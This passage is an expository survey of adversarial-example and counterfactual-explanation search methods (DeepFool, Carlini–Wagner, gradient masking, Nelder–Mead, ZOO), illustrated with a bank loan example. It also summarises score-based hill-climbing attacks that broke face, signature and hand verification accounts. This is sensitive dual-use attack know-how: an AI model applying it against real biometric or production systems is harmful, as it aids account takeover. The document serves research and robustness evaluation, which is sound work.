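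DeepFool's main advantage was speed. On one network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for the method of Szegedy and colleagues. Its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's vector length, against 2.4% for the slower method. A single step along the signs of the gradient took 0.18 seconds but produced perturbations about five times as large.

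### Carlini and Wagner's procedure

Carlini and Wagner accepted a slower search in return for smaller perturbations. Their L2 attack minimises the squared distance plus c times a hinge penalty.

They begin by changing variables, so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The program doesn't adjust the pixel x′ directly but a number w, with

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a legal pixel. A pixel of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.1, and raising w to 2 gives 0.98. The slope of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), so the pixel changes more slowly as it nears 0 or 1.

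Carlini and Wagner compared the change of variables with two simpler methods on handwritten digits. One clips pixels back into range after every step, which can disrupt optimisers that use information from earlier steps. The other clips them inside the objective, which can leave the search stuck on a flat spot. For randomly chosen target labels, clipping after each step worked about as well as the change of variables, with average distances from the original image of 3.41 and 3.47. Clipping inside the objective did worse, at 4.11.

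The next step is to search for the weight c. On the bank's curved score, the hinge is max(0, −2f), and the smallest c that takes the applicant from (1, 1) to the boundary is 0.5. A search by halving might first try 1 and then 0.5, which both succeed. At 0.25, the objective is lowest at (1.33, 1.33), where she scores −2.22 and the bank refuses her, so the program would then try 0.375, and so on. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 such rounds, each with 10,000 steps of the ADAM optimiser, or up to 200,000 gradients per image.

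Every weight above the threshold puts the minimum at (2, 2), but a large weight makes it hard for the search to settle there. With plain gradient descent, a step size of 0.1 and a weight of 10, the first step moves the applicant from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The penalty is then 0, and the distance term moves her back through (2.6, 2.6) and (2.28, 2.28) to (2.02, 2.02). The next step takes her to (1.82, 1.82), where the bank refuses her, and the one after that takes her beyond (5, 5). With a weight of 0.6, the first step is only 0.12 in each feature, and she never goes past (2.04, 2.04). A program should also keep the best point it has seen, because the last one may be far worse.

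Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but worse than some more distant one. Carlini and Wagner therefore restart the search from random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. Restarts make a bad result less likely but can't rule it out.

A final step rounds the pixels to the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store. For very small perturbations, rounding can undo the change of label. The program then adjusts one pixel at a time until the label changes again.

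### Gradients that produce usable advice

The same gradient search can produce explanations. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019) wanted to tell refused loan applicants what to change without revealing the bank's algorithm. Their method, CADEX, follows the gradient with ADAM until the decision changes, and uses masks to restrict which features it can alter.

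CADEX builds one mask by sorting the features by the size of their slopes at the start and letting only the steepest few change. On the bank's original linear score, with gradient (3, 4), a mask that allows one feature to change lets the applicant change only her savings, and the search ends near (1, 1.75). If CADEX skips the steepest feature, the search ends at (2, 1) instead, which gives her a second option. A second mask blocks changes in the wrong direction, so CADEX never suggests becoming younger or having fewer children. For categories such as type of housing, the search passes through fractional values but tests the decision only on a version with exactly one category selected.

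Moore and colleagues tried this on 1,000 German loan records and a small network with 15 hidden units. They generated ten explanations per applicant by skipping between zero and nine of the steepest features.

CADEX has no distance term, so the optimiser determines which kind of distance the search keeps small. ADAM rescales each feature's slope by its recent size, so slopes of 3 and 4 produce equal steps. Without a limit on how many features can change, the applicant would therefore end near (1.43, 1.43), the point that minimises L∞ distance.

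The mask can also pick the wrong feature on a curved boundary, because it relies on the slopes at the starting point. Suppose the bank again adds 10(x₁ − 1)² to the linear score for incomes above 1. The gradient at (1, 1) is still (3, 4), so CADEX would raise savings by 0.75, although raising income by 0.42 would be enough. Trying each feature in turn would reveal this with little extra computation.

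### How close the methods get

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They scored each attack across all images by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack had found for each image, so an attack that always matched the smallest would score 100%.

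These are scores for straight-line distance on CIFAR-10, using one implementation of each attack:

| Attack | Average of five models | Undefended model | Model with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9 | 98.0 | 83.2 |
| APGD | 92.9 | 97.9 | 92.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 81.8 | 96.0 | 79.0 |
| FAB | 75.4 | 96.9 | 1.2 |
| DeepFool | 40.6 | 67.2 | 0.9 |

DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") has no penalty weight. It steps in the gradient's direction, then rescales the whole perturbation to a set length. It shortens that length slightly when the decision has changed and increases it slightly when it hasn't. APGD looks for the worst error within a fixed distance, so Cinà and colleagues ran it repeatedly with different distances to find the smallest that worked. FAB moves towards a straight-line approximation of the boundary, as DeepFool does, but also pulls each step back towards the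 original image. FAB scores much better than DeepFool on the undefended model.

DeepFool's low average is partly due to its stopping early. On four of the five models, it used fewer than 100 forward passes per image, well short of its limit. By contrast, the Carlini–Wagner attack's original settings allow 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 400,000 passes, which Cinà and colleagues had to cut to 2,000. The attack still reached 96% on the undefended model.

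The choice of software mattered almost as much as the choice of attack. Scores for the Carlini–Wagner attack on the undefended model ranged from 65% to 96% across five libraries. Restarts help only when there is enough computing time to finish each one. One library's version of APGD restarted five times by default and used up its allowance before it could try smaller distances, so it scored 26% for L1 distance, compared with 91% for the original code.

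Low and middling scores should be read with care, however. One library's APGD made a single forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it never searched, yet it scored 66% on the undefended model when, by the definition of the score, it should have been close to 0. The scores in the table are more trustworthy because these implementations nearly always changed the decision on the two models shown. Still, no attack averaged 100%, which means that for some images a different attack found a closer crossing.

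### When the gradient misleads

A model's owner can make the gradient useless without changing any decisions. Suppose the bank rounds its original linear score down to a whole number. Scores of 0 or more stay at 0 or more, and negative scores stay negative, so the decision boundary doesn't move. But the rounded score is flat except where it jumps from one whole number to the next, so the software returns a gradient of (0, 0). DeepFool would then have to divide by zero, and Carlini and Wagner's search wouldn't move.

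The nearest crossing is still at (1.36, 1.48), only 0.6 away. A customer who sees only the rounded score can reach a crossing by adding savings in steps of 0.25. Her score goes from −3 to −2, then −1, then 0, and the bank accepts her at (1, 1.75). This is an example of gradient masking, because she had less access than the developer but found a crossing that the developer's search missed.

Masking can also arise when the search uses the network's probabilities instead of its raw scores. When a probability is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is almost zero. For a penalty based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original images, compared with about one half at the closest adversarial examples. In their tests with randomly chosen target labels, the same hinge succeeded on 44% of digits when applied to probabilities and on 100% when applied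 to raw scores.

This helps to explain why defensive distillation seemed to work and then failed. The defence had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Its designers train a network with its scores divided by a constant, then run it without the division, which makes the scores much larger. If the bank multiplied its score by 100, the applicant would score −300. Her probability of acceptance would be about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as 0, and its gradient would be 0 too. But the score itself would have a gradient of (300, 400), and DeepFool's formula would still give (0.36, 0.48). When the designers tested distillation against an earlier attack that used raw scores, they changed the attack to use probabilities. Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores and found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

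In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. Some of the seven included steps with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed from one run to the next, or used such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

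For steps without a derivative, they ran the model unchanged in the forward pass and substituted a smooth approximation in the backward pass. In the bank's case, the program would keep the rounding when it computes the score and ignore it when it computes the gradient. The gradient is then (3, 4) again, and DeepFool's first step reaches the boundary. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

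The last column of the *AttackBench* table comes from a defence called k-winners-take-all. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch units on or off and make the network's score jump. DeepFool changed the label of every image on this model, so its success rate alone would not have shown a problem, but its perturbations were so large that it scored 0.9%.

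APGD, which also uses gradients, scored 92.8% on the same model. DeepFool and FAB use the gradient's length to estimate the distance to the boundary, while APGD and DDN use only its direction and set the step length separately. The most likely explanation is that the defence made the gradient's length meaningless but left its direction partly useful. Masking can therefore be partial, and its effect depends on how a search uses the gradient.

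The clearest sign that gradients are misleading a search is that another search with less access finds closer crossings. The developer can do everything the customer can, so a good gradient search shouldn't do worse than one that uses only scores. Other warning signs are that one large step works better than many small ones, or that random noise succeeds where the search fails. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, including trying at least one attack that uses no gradients. They also recommend testing with no limit on distance, since any working attack should then succeed every time. Cinà and colleagues apply this check in *AttackBench*, but DeepFool's result on the masked model shows that an attack can pass it and still do badly.

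AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, makes this comparison part of a standard test. It runs two versions of APGD, then FAB, and then Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores. It counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. Specialists still advise designing an extra attack for each new defence, because a fixed set may miss a weakness that someone who understands the defence would try first.

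None of these signs is enough to identify the cause. On the curved score x₁x₂ − 4, a customer who sees only scores could find (2, 2) while DeepFool stops at (2.5, 2.5), even though the gradient there is accurate and DeepFool only stopped too soon. Agreement between the two searches doesn't prove that either found the closest crossing, since both may have missed it. Only an exact solver can show that nothing closer exists. But finding a closer crossing, by any method, proves that the first result wasn't the closest, and that the bank was about to advise the applicant to make a larger change than necessary.

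Bouchet and Vidal suggest combining the two types of search from the start, alternating gradient-based attack steps with direct search, which compares values at chosen points and uses no derivatives. In experiments on three problems, including one on counterfactual explanations, the attack steps alone were unreliable, but the combined method was faster than standard derivative-free methods and just as reliable. Under mild assumptions, the direct search also guarantees that the method eventually approaches a local solution, though this need not be the closest crossing.

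### Decision trees and other models without slopes

Banks often use tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 2, and its output changes only when an applicant's values cross a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with the rounded score, but here nobody has tried to hide anything, and the developer can still read every threshold.

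Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues, in *Actionable Interpretability through Optimizable Counterfactual Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, use those thresholds to build a smooth copy of the model. They replace each yes-or-no question with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold, and then search the copy with gradients. A steepness setting, σ, controls how sharp the curve is. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a threshold of 2, it has these effects:

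| Steepness σ | Value of the smoothed answer (true value 0) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 4 × 10⁻⁴² |

A gentle curve gives the search a gradient to follow but misrepresents the tree, and making it steeper improves the match but brings back the vanishing gradient. Lucic and colleagues therefore tune the steepness along with the other settings. They use the copy only for its gradient. The penalty applies until the original ensemble changes its decision, so an imperfect copy can misdirect the search but can't make it accept a point that leaves that decision unchanged.

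They compared the method with Feature Tweaking, which looks for branches of single trees that lead to the desired answer and moves the applicant just past the thresholds on the way. Changing one tree's answer may not change the ensemble's, so Feature Tweaking sometimes finds nothing. On a dataset of wine ratings, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean straight-line distances were as follows:

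| Model | Smoothed search | Feature Tweaking | Share of cases where the smoothed search was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.258 | 0.259 | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.124 | 0.151 | 51% |
| Boosted trees | 0.135 | 0.229, with some cases unsolved | 96% |

The smoothed search brings a clear improvement only for boosted trees. For single trees the gain is too small to matter, and it may arise only because Feature Tweaking steps a fixed margin past each threshold. For random forests the smoothed search found closer counterfactuals on average, but it found the closer one in only about half the cases, and under L1 distance it was slightly worse, at 0.199 against 0.185.

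Lucic and colleagues say that their search is guaranteed to find the best counterfactual if the copy is close to the original and the objective is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate local minima. The objective for a tree ensemble will rarely be convex. Under the earlier rule that accepts either an income or savings of at least 2, for example, gradient descent on a smoothed version may find the larger of the two changes that lead to acceptance.

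Smoothing requires access to the thresholds. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues avoid this in *FIMAP* by training a neural network to imitate the model's decisions on a set of examples. They then use the imitation's gradients to train a second network to produce small perturbations that change the imitation's decisions. After training, each new explanation takes one pass through the second network, whereas Wachter and colleagues' method runs a new search for every person.

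The imitation's boundary will differ somewhat from the real one, and the training never tests the perturbed inputs on the original model. If the bank's imitation had learned the boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 9.9 instead of 10, its closest crossing for the applicant would be (1.348, 1.464). Her score from the real model there would be −0.1, which is still a refusal, so the bank would need to run each suggestion through the real model before giving it to her.

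## Searching with confidence values when there are few features: hill climbing and Nelder–Mead

If a bank returns a confidence value with each decision, a customer without access to the model's gradient can still try several applications and see which comes closest to acceptance. Hill climbing and the Nelder–Mead method, two of the oldest direct searches, work this way and suit problems with a few features.

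### Hill climbing

In each round of hill climbing, the searcher submits every neighbour of her current point and moves to the one with the highest score. She stops when the bank accepts her, or when no neighbour scores higher than her current point.

Suppose the refused applicant at (1, 1) faces the original linear score, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, and her neighbours are the four points she reaches by raising or lowering one feature by 0.1. Her score is −3. Raising income gives −2.7 and raising savings gives −2.6, while lowering either makes the score worse, so she raises savings. Because the score is linear, she makes the same choice in every round. After seven rounds she is at (1, 1.7) with a score of −0.2, and the eighth takes her to (1, 1.8), where she scores 0.2 and the bank accepts her.

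The search used 32 queries, four in each of eight rounds, and found a change of 0.8. The best change to a single feature is 0.75, so the step size made her overshoot by 0.05. One more query, halfway between her last refusal and her first acceptance, finds (1, 1.75) exactly. She could also have saved seven queries by not resubmitting the point she had just left.

Hill climbing on the score ignores distance. At each step it changes the feature that moves the score most, so on a linear score it finds roughly the smallest L1 change and misses the mixed change, which has a shorter straight-line distance of 0.6. To include distance, the applicant can minimise the squared score plus the squared straight-line distance from (1, 1). This is Wachter and colleagues' objective with a penalty weight of 1 and a target score of 0. If the bank reports a probability p and she knows it uses the logistic formula,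 she can recover the score as ln(p/(1 − p)).

With this objective she raises savings six times and then income twice, reaching (1.2, 1.6), where the bank accepts her with a score of 0. The search also takes 32 queries, and the distance is 0.63. Four more queries show that no neighbour is better: the objective is 0.40 at (1.2, 1.6) and at least 0.45 at all four neighbours. At (1.3, 1.5) the objective is only 0.35, but she can't get there without changing both features at once. The objective has a single minimum, so the search got stuck only because of the moves it allows. She was lucky here, because (1.3, 1.5) scores −0.1 and the bank would have refused her.

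### Nelder–Mead

John Nelder and Roger Mead published a more flexible search in 1965. It keeps a simplex, a figure with one more corner than there are features, so with two features it is a triangle. The searcher evaluates the objective at each corner, then repeatedly replaces the worst corner. The original paper left some rules for ties unclear. Lagarias, Reeds and colleagues (1998), in *Convergence Properties of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method in Low Dimensions*, give a version that settles them. Each round goes as follows when lower values are better:

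1. Order the corners from best to worst, and find the centre of all the corners except the worst.
2. Reflect the worst corner through the centre to a point equally far on the other side. If this point is better than the second-worst corner but no better than the best, it replaces the worst corner and the round ends.
3. If the reflected point is better than the best corner, expand: try a point twice as far from the centre in the same direction. The better of the two replaces the worst corner.
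4. If the reflected point is no better than the second-worst corner, contract. When it still beats the worst corner, try the point halfway between it and the centre, and keep that if it is at least as good as the reflected point. Otherwise try the point halfway between the worst corner and the centre, and keep that if it beats the worst corner.
5. If the contraction fails, shrink: keep the best corner and move every other corner halfway towards it.

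The applicant can start with a triangle whose corners are (1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), where the squared score plus squared distance is 9, 7.30 and 6.77. The worst corner is her original application, (1, 1). She reflects it through the midpoint of the other two, (1.05, 1.05), and reaches (1.1, 1.1), where the value is 5.31. This is lower than at any corner, so she expands to (1.15, 1.15), where the value is 3.85. The search continues with the triangle whose corners are (1.15, 1.15), (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1).

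| Round | Move | New corner | Objective | Score | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expansion | (1.15, 1.15) | 3.85 | −1.95 | 5 |
| 2 | Expansion | (1.025, 1.375) | 2.17 | −1.43 | 7 |
| 3 | Expansion | (1.263, 1.588) | 0.433 | 0.14 | 9 |
| 4 | Reflection | (1.138, 1.813) | 1.118 | 0.66 | 10 |
| 5 | Contraction | (1.113, 1.538) | 0.564 | −0.51 | 12 |
| 10 | Reflection | (1.338, 1.463) | 0.347 | −0.14 | 22 |

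The bank accepts her in the third round, at a distance of 0.64, after nine queries including her original application. Nelder–Mead expanded the triangle three times in a row, when larger steps were useful, whereas hill climbing took the same small step every time.

By the tenth round the objective is within 0.001 of its minimum, but the application at the newest corner is refused. The search has again stopped short of the boundary because of the squared penalty, so the applicant should record every accepted point she finds along the way or aim for a score slightly above 0.

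For a score this simple, both searches use more queries than necessary. The first three corners score −3, −2.7 and −2.6, which gives slopes of 3 and 4. With those slopes, DeepFool's formula gives (1.36, 1.48) directly. Direct search is more useful when slopes are unreliable, for example because the score jumps or is noisy, but the step size still matters. If the bank rounds the linear score down to a whole number, no step of 0.1 from (1, 1) raises it, so hill climbing stops at once. Steps of 0.25 in savings, however, reach acceptance in three moves.

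Nelder–Mead also makes little use of the scores' exact values. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes it as relying solely on comparisons between function values. If the applicant were maximizing only the score, she would need to know only which of two applications came closer to acceptance. Once her objective also includes distance, she needs the actual scores, because she has to weigh an improvement in score against a larger perturbation.

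### The same searches with decisions only

Now suppose the bank hides the confidence value. The applicant at (1, 1) tries the four neighbouring points again and gets four refusals. Raising savings by 0.1 brings her closer to a loan and lowering savings takes her further away, but the bank refuses both. Hill climbing therefore has no reason to prefer any direction and stops after its first round.

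If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, all three corners of the Nelder–Mead triangle have a value of 1. Under the tie rules of Lagarias and colleagues, the corners keep their original order, so (1, 1) counts as the best and (1, 1.1) as the worst. Reflecting the worst corner gives (1.1, 0.9), which is also refused. This is no better than the worst corner, so the applicant tries the contraction point (1.025, 1.05) and is refused again. The triangle then shrinks towards (1, 1), and the next round goes the same way.

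Each round takes four queries and halves the triangle's sides. After ten rounds and 43 queries, the sides are about 0.0001 long. SciPy, a widely used Python library, stops by default when the simplex (here, the triangle) is smaller than 0.0001 and the values at its corners differ by less than 0.0001, according to *Learning Interaction Kernels for Nonlocal Bacterial Growth Models* (2026). Both conditions now hold, so SciPy would report convergence at the application the bank had already refused. The search never queried a point more than 0.15 from (1, 1), and the nearest acceptance is 0.6 away.

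Keeping the distance term doesn't help. Distance is then the only thing that varies between refused points, so the search moves back to (1, 1). A larger first triangle might happen to include an accepted corner, and methods that succeed without confidence values do start from an accepted input. With the confidence value, Nelder–Mead found an accepted point from the same small triangle in nine queries.

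### Use in explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, a set of slides from LMU Munich's Interpretable Machine Learning course, uses Nelder–Mead to minimise Wachter and colleagues' objective without the gradients they used. The program starts with some penalty weight, runs Nelder–Mead, and repeats with a higher weight if the prediction has not reached its target. Because the squared penalty leaves the prediction short of its target, the loop also needs a tolerance or a target beyond the decision boundary.

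Software for practitioners mostly uses other methods. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) describe the R package *counterfactuals*, which contains three methods, none of them Nelder–Mead. These methods use the model's predicted probabilities or numerical predictions, so they need score access. They also use a dataset of earlier cases, which an outside customer wouldn't have.

WhatIf, the simplest of the three, searches the people in the dataset who receive the desired prediction and returns the features of the one most similar to the applicant. NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations) is a form of hill climbing that also finds a similar person, but copies that person's values into the application one feature at a time. In each round it tries every remaining feature and keeps the change with the highest reward, which can be the improvement in the prediction per unit of distance.

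Suppose the closest accepted customer in the bank's records is at (1.4, 1.9). NICE would try (1.4, 1), which scores −1.8, and (1, 1.9), which scores 0.6. It would choose the second and stop after two candidates. The change of 0.9 is larger than necessary because NICE can copy only values that another customer has.

MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters a population of candidates. It searches for candidates that produce the desired prediction, stay close to the original input, change few features and resemble real data, all at once. It returns a set of candidates that make different trade-offs, some of which may not change the decision. In Dandl and colleagues' example, a customer had a 38.2% predicted chance of being a good credit risk, and the goal was to raise this to at least 60%. Only 22 of the 53 candidates MOC returned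 reached the goal, so the user has to filter the results before giving advice.

They then tested the package on six datasets, with five models for each. WhatIf was the fastest and scaled best to larger datasets, but its counterfactuals were the furthest from the original cases and changed the most features. NICE took about twice as long as MOC when there were many features, but was faster than MOC on the smaller samples of a dataset with six features.

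These timings are for a modified NICE, which continues after its first success and runs once for each of three reward functions. With 100 features, each run may need to test 5,050 candidates. The original method stops at the first success and would often finish much sooner, so we can learn little about its speed from this comparison.

Guidotti compared a wider range of methods in *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them* and reached a compatible conclusion. Methods that build synthetic examples by optimisation were typically inefficient, while methods that use records of real people or real feature values usually offered better trade-offs. No method did well on every property he measured.

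### Match scores in biometrics

Attackers can run similar searches when the confidence value is a match score. A face verification system scores how similar a new image is to the stored record of the person someone claims to be, and accepts the claim if the score is above a threshold. If the system also reveals the score, an attacker can tell which of two wrong faces came closer.

In *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System* (2009), Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues tested this on 200 accounts in a system that reduced each face to 91 numbers. Unlike the simple hill climbing above, their search drew groups of candidates from a statistical model of faces and used the best-scoring ones to adjust the model. They built the model from 70 people whose accounts they did not attack.

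| Rate at which the system wrongly accepts strangers | Accounts broken | Average comparisons | Expected by trying faces at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 840 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 98.5% | 1,068 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 86% | 4,492 | 10,000 |

The scores helped most at the strictest setting, where a random search is slowest. At the loosest setting, they saved only 16% of the comparisons. Galbally and colleagues add that a random search needs a large collection of real faces, whereas their method needs only a few to start.

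At the strictest setting, every version of the attack that performed well failed to break the same 28 accounts. Other pictures of those accounts' real owners didn't pass the threshold either, so the attack had broken every account that its owner could have used. But this setting also rejected half of all genuine attempts, which few operators would tolerate.

The averages include only the accounts that were broken. In the best run at the strictest setting, the average was 4,275 comparisons, and the limit was 25,000 per account. If the 28 failures each ran to that limit, the average for all 200 accounts was about 7,200. That is still below 10,000, but the advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table.

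Two further attacks were based on Nelder–Mead, under the name "uphill simplex" because the search maximises a match score. *Hill-Climbing Attack Based on the Uphill Simplex Algorithm* (Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues, 2011) applied it to a signature verification system, using databases of 330 and 400 people. Over 90% of the attacks succeeded, and they needed few scores.

In a second study, *Inverse Biometrics* (2012), Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues tried to reconstruct the shapes of people's hands from match scores. The dataset had 144 people with ten images each. A program drew synthetic hands from 50 parameters, which the simplex search adjusted without knowing what the stored records contained. A reconstruction succeeded if the system would have accepted it at a setting that wrongly accepts fewer than one stranger in 1,000. The search succeeded for 60% of hands when the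 records left out finger lengths and for 70% when they included them. Storing more detail about a hand can therefore make it easier to reconstruct.

These searches averaged 106 and 120 rounds. Setting up a simplex with 50 parameters takes 51 comparisons, and most rounds take one or two more. A typical search would therefore need about 160 to 290 comparisons, unless the simplex had to shrink. Trying strangers' hands at random would take more than 1,000. Rounding the match scores has some appeal as a defence because it would hide small improvements from such an attacker.

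### Local optima and categories

Both searches choose a direction from the scores of nearby points, so they can miss a better crossing elsewhere. Suppose the bank again adds 10(x₁ − 1)² to the linear score for incomes above 1. At (1, 1), raising income by 0.1 and raising savings by 0.1 both improve the score by exactly 0.4. If hill climbing breaks the tie in favour of income, each further step gains more than the last, and the bank accepts the applicant at (1.5, 1). If it always breaks ties in favour of savings, it reaches the same tie at every step and ends at (1, 1.8). The order in which a program lists the features can therefore determine whether the applicant is told she needs 0.5 more income or 0.8 more savings.

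A score can also peak below the threshold, then fall before rising to acceptance further away. Either search may then stop at the first peak. Restarts reduce this risk but don't remove it, as with gradient searches.

Categories are also a problem for Nelder–Mead, because it averages its corners and there is no meaningful average of renting a home and owning one. According to the Interpretable Machine Learning slides, the limits of Wachter and colleagues' approach include that it handles only numerical features and returns only one answer. A searcher can run Nelder–Mead once for each combination of categories, as Wachter and colleagues did with their race variable, but ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 runs.

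Hill climbing works better than Nelder–Mead with categorical features, because a neighbour can be the same application with one category changed. NICE copies categories from a real person, and MOC swaps them at random.

### When Nelder–Mead stops in the wrong place

Nelder–Mead can fail even on a smooth function with one minimum. McKinnon (1998), in *Convergence of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method to a Nonstationary Point*, gives a family of examples, one of which is

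f(x, y) = 6x² + y + y² for x ≥ 0, and 360x² + y + y² for x < 0.

The function's minimum is −0.25, at (0, −0.5). The search starts from a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and roughly (0.84, −0.59), where the function equals 0, 8 and 4.0. Reflecting (1, 1) lands on the steep side, where the value is 9.8, so the search contracts the triangle instead. This happens again in every later round. The corner at (0, 0) never moves, and the other two close in on it.

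The triangle flattens as it shrinks. After 20 rounds, its newest corner is about 0.028 from (0, 0) horizontally but only 0.00002 vertically. The triangle has almost no height left, so the search converges to (0, 0), even though any small step straight down from there would lower the value.

McKinnon also proved that this pattern can't occur if a function has more than three continuous derivatives. It therefore can't occur with the applicant's squared score plus squared distance, because the bank's score is linear. But many practical objectives have sharp bends. The L1 norm has them wherever a feature is unchanged, and neural networks built from piecewise linear units have them too. The failure also requires a particular kind of starting triangle. In this example, the corner that stays put must lie exactly on the line where the two formulas meet.

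A simple remedy is to restart from the best point with a new triangle. In McKinnon's example, a new triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) escapes on its first reflection, to (0.1, −0.1), where the value is −0.03. *Learning Interaction Kernels for Nonlocal Bacterial Growth Models* restarts in this way until a new run improves the best value by less than one part in 10,000.

*Complexity Analysis of the Regular Simplicial Search Method* (2025) describes modified versions of Nelder–Mead by Kelley and Tseng that require each step to improve the objective by a sufficient amount. Tseng's version also keeps the triangle from becoming too thin, and McKinnon notes that it does not stay stuck on his examples.

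The original Nelder–Mead method has few guarantees. Lagarias and colleagues proved that it finds the minimum of a strictly convex function of one variable. For strictly convex functions of two variables, they proved only that the triangle shrinks to a point and that the function values at its corners approach the same value. *Convergence of the Nelder-Mead method* (Galántai, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the simplex converges in up to eight dimensions, though not necessarily to a minimum. Since the search uses only the order of the function values, it can produce the same sequence of simplices for different functions, and the end point may be a minimum of one but not of another.

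Nelder reportedly said of the method, "Mathematicians hate it because you can't prove convergence," and added that engineers seem to love it because it often works (Harvey Mudd College, *Nelder-Mead method*). The lack of a proof matters less to an applicant than to most users, because she can check whether the bank accepts a point. If the search stops early, she may find no accepted point, or one farther from her original application than necessary, but she won't mistake a refusal for an acceptance.

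### More features, many more queries

Nelder–Mead remains a reasonable choice for very small problems. *Data-driven calibration of a two-dimensional traffic flow model* (2026) uses it for a problem with three variables, but notes that it can become inefficient in high dimensions. McKinnon mentions earlier tests in which it often failed on smooth functions with as few as eight variables.

In 2006, Lixing Han and Michael Neumann studied how Nelder–Mead's performance declines as variables are added, using one of the easiest functions to minimize, the sum of the squares of the variables. They started the simplex with one corner at the minimum and measured how fast the other corners approached it. The more variables there were, the less the simplex shrank per round.

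Gao and Han (2010), in *Implementing the Nelder-Mead simplex algorithm with adaptive parameters*, offered a further explanation. They proved that, for a broad class of bowl-shaped functions, each expansion or contraction lowers the sum of the function's values at the simplex's corners by at least an amount that contains the factor (n − 1)/(2n²), where n is the number of variables. This factor shrinks from 1/8 for two variables to about 1/122 for 60. In their experiments, the search also spent most of its rounds on reflections, which move the simplex without changing its size.

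They proposed gentler moves for larger problems. The expansion factor becomes 1 + 2/n instead of 2, the contraction factor 0.75 − 1/(2n) instead of 0.5, and the shrink factor 1 − 1/n instead of 0.5. With two variables, these are the standard values, so the applicant's search would not change. With 50, an expansion goes only 4% further than a reflection, and a shrink moves each corner only 2% of the way towards the best one. These are the numbers of evaluations for the sum of squares, starting with every variable at 1:

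| Variables | Standard Nelder–Mead | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,228 | 898 |
| 20 | 12,614 | 2,259 |
| 40 | 75,569 | 7,122 |
| 60 | 114,377 | 13,754 |

The adaptive version also ended closer to the minimum in every case. On a harder test function with 36 variables and a minimum of 0, the standard method was still at 51 after a million evaluations, while the adaptive one came within 0.00000002 of the minimum after about 119,000. But on two other test problems, the adaptive version often needed more evaluations than the standard one. Gao and Han did not prove that it converges, and they warned that it may fail in the same ways as the standard method.

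Gao and Han measured how long the search took to settle at a minimum. The hand reconstructions only had to cross a threshold, which may be why they succeeded in about 100 rounds even with 50 parameters. Lagarias and colleagues regarded Nelder–Mead's rapid early progress as the main mystery about the method, and a search that stops at the first acceptance may need only that progress.

Anyone who also wants the closest crossing has to keep searching, and by then comparing the simplex's corners wastes scores. With 60 variables, 61 evaluations are enough to estimate the whole gradient of the sum of squares, and one downhill step of half that gradient lands almost exactly on the minimum.

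## Searching with confidence values when there are thousands of features

The method of finite differences estimates a gradient by changing one feature at a time. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a searcher who sees only confidence values needs 150,529 queries to estimate one gradient this way. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Google's image-labelling service. At that rate, one gradient would have cost about $226.

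### A few features at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack using only confidence values. Its program measures the slope for each feature with one query on either side of the current value. This is more accurate than a one-sided difference when the score curves, but a full gradient for Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, would need 536,406 queries. The program instead picks 128 features at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those features with ADAM and picks again.

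The attack applied the hinge to the logarithms of the confidence values. With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the difference between the logarithms for two classes equals the difference between their raw scores. The search therefore avoids the nearly flat probabilities that had hindered earlier attacks, provided the interface reports the confidence values to enough digits.

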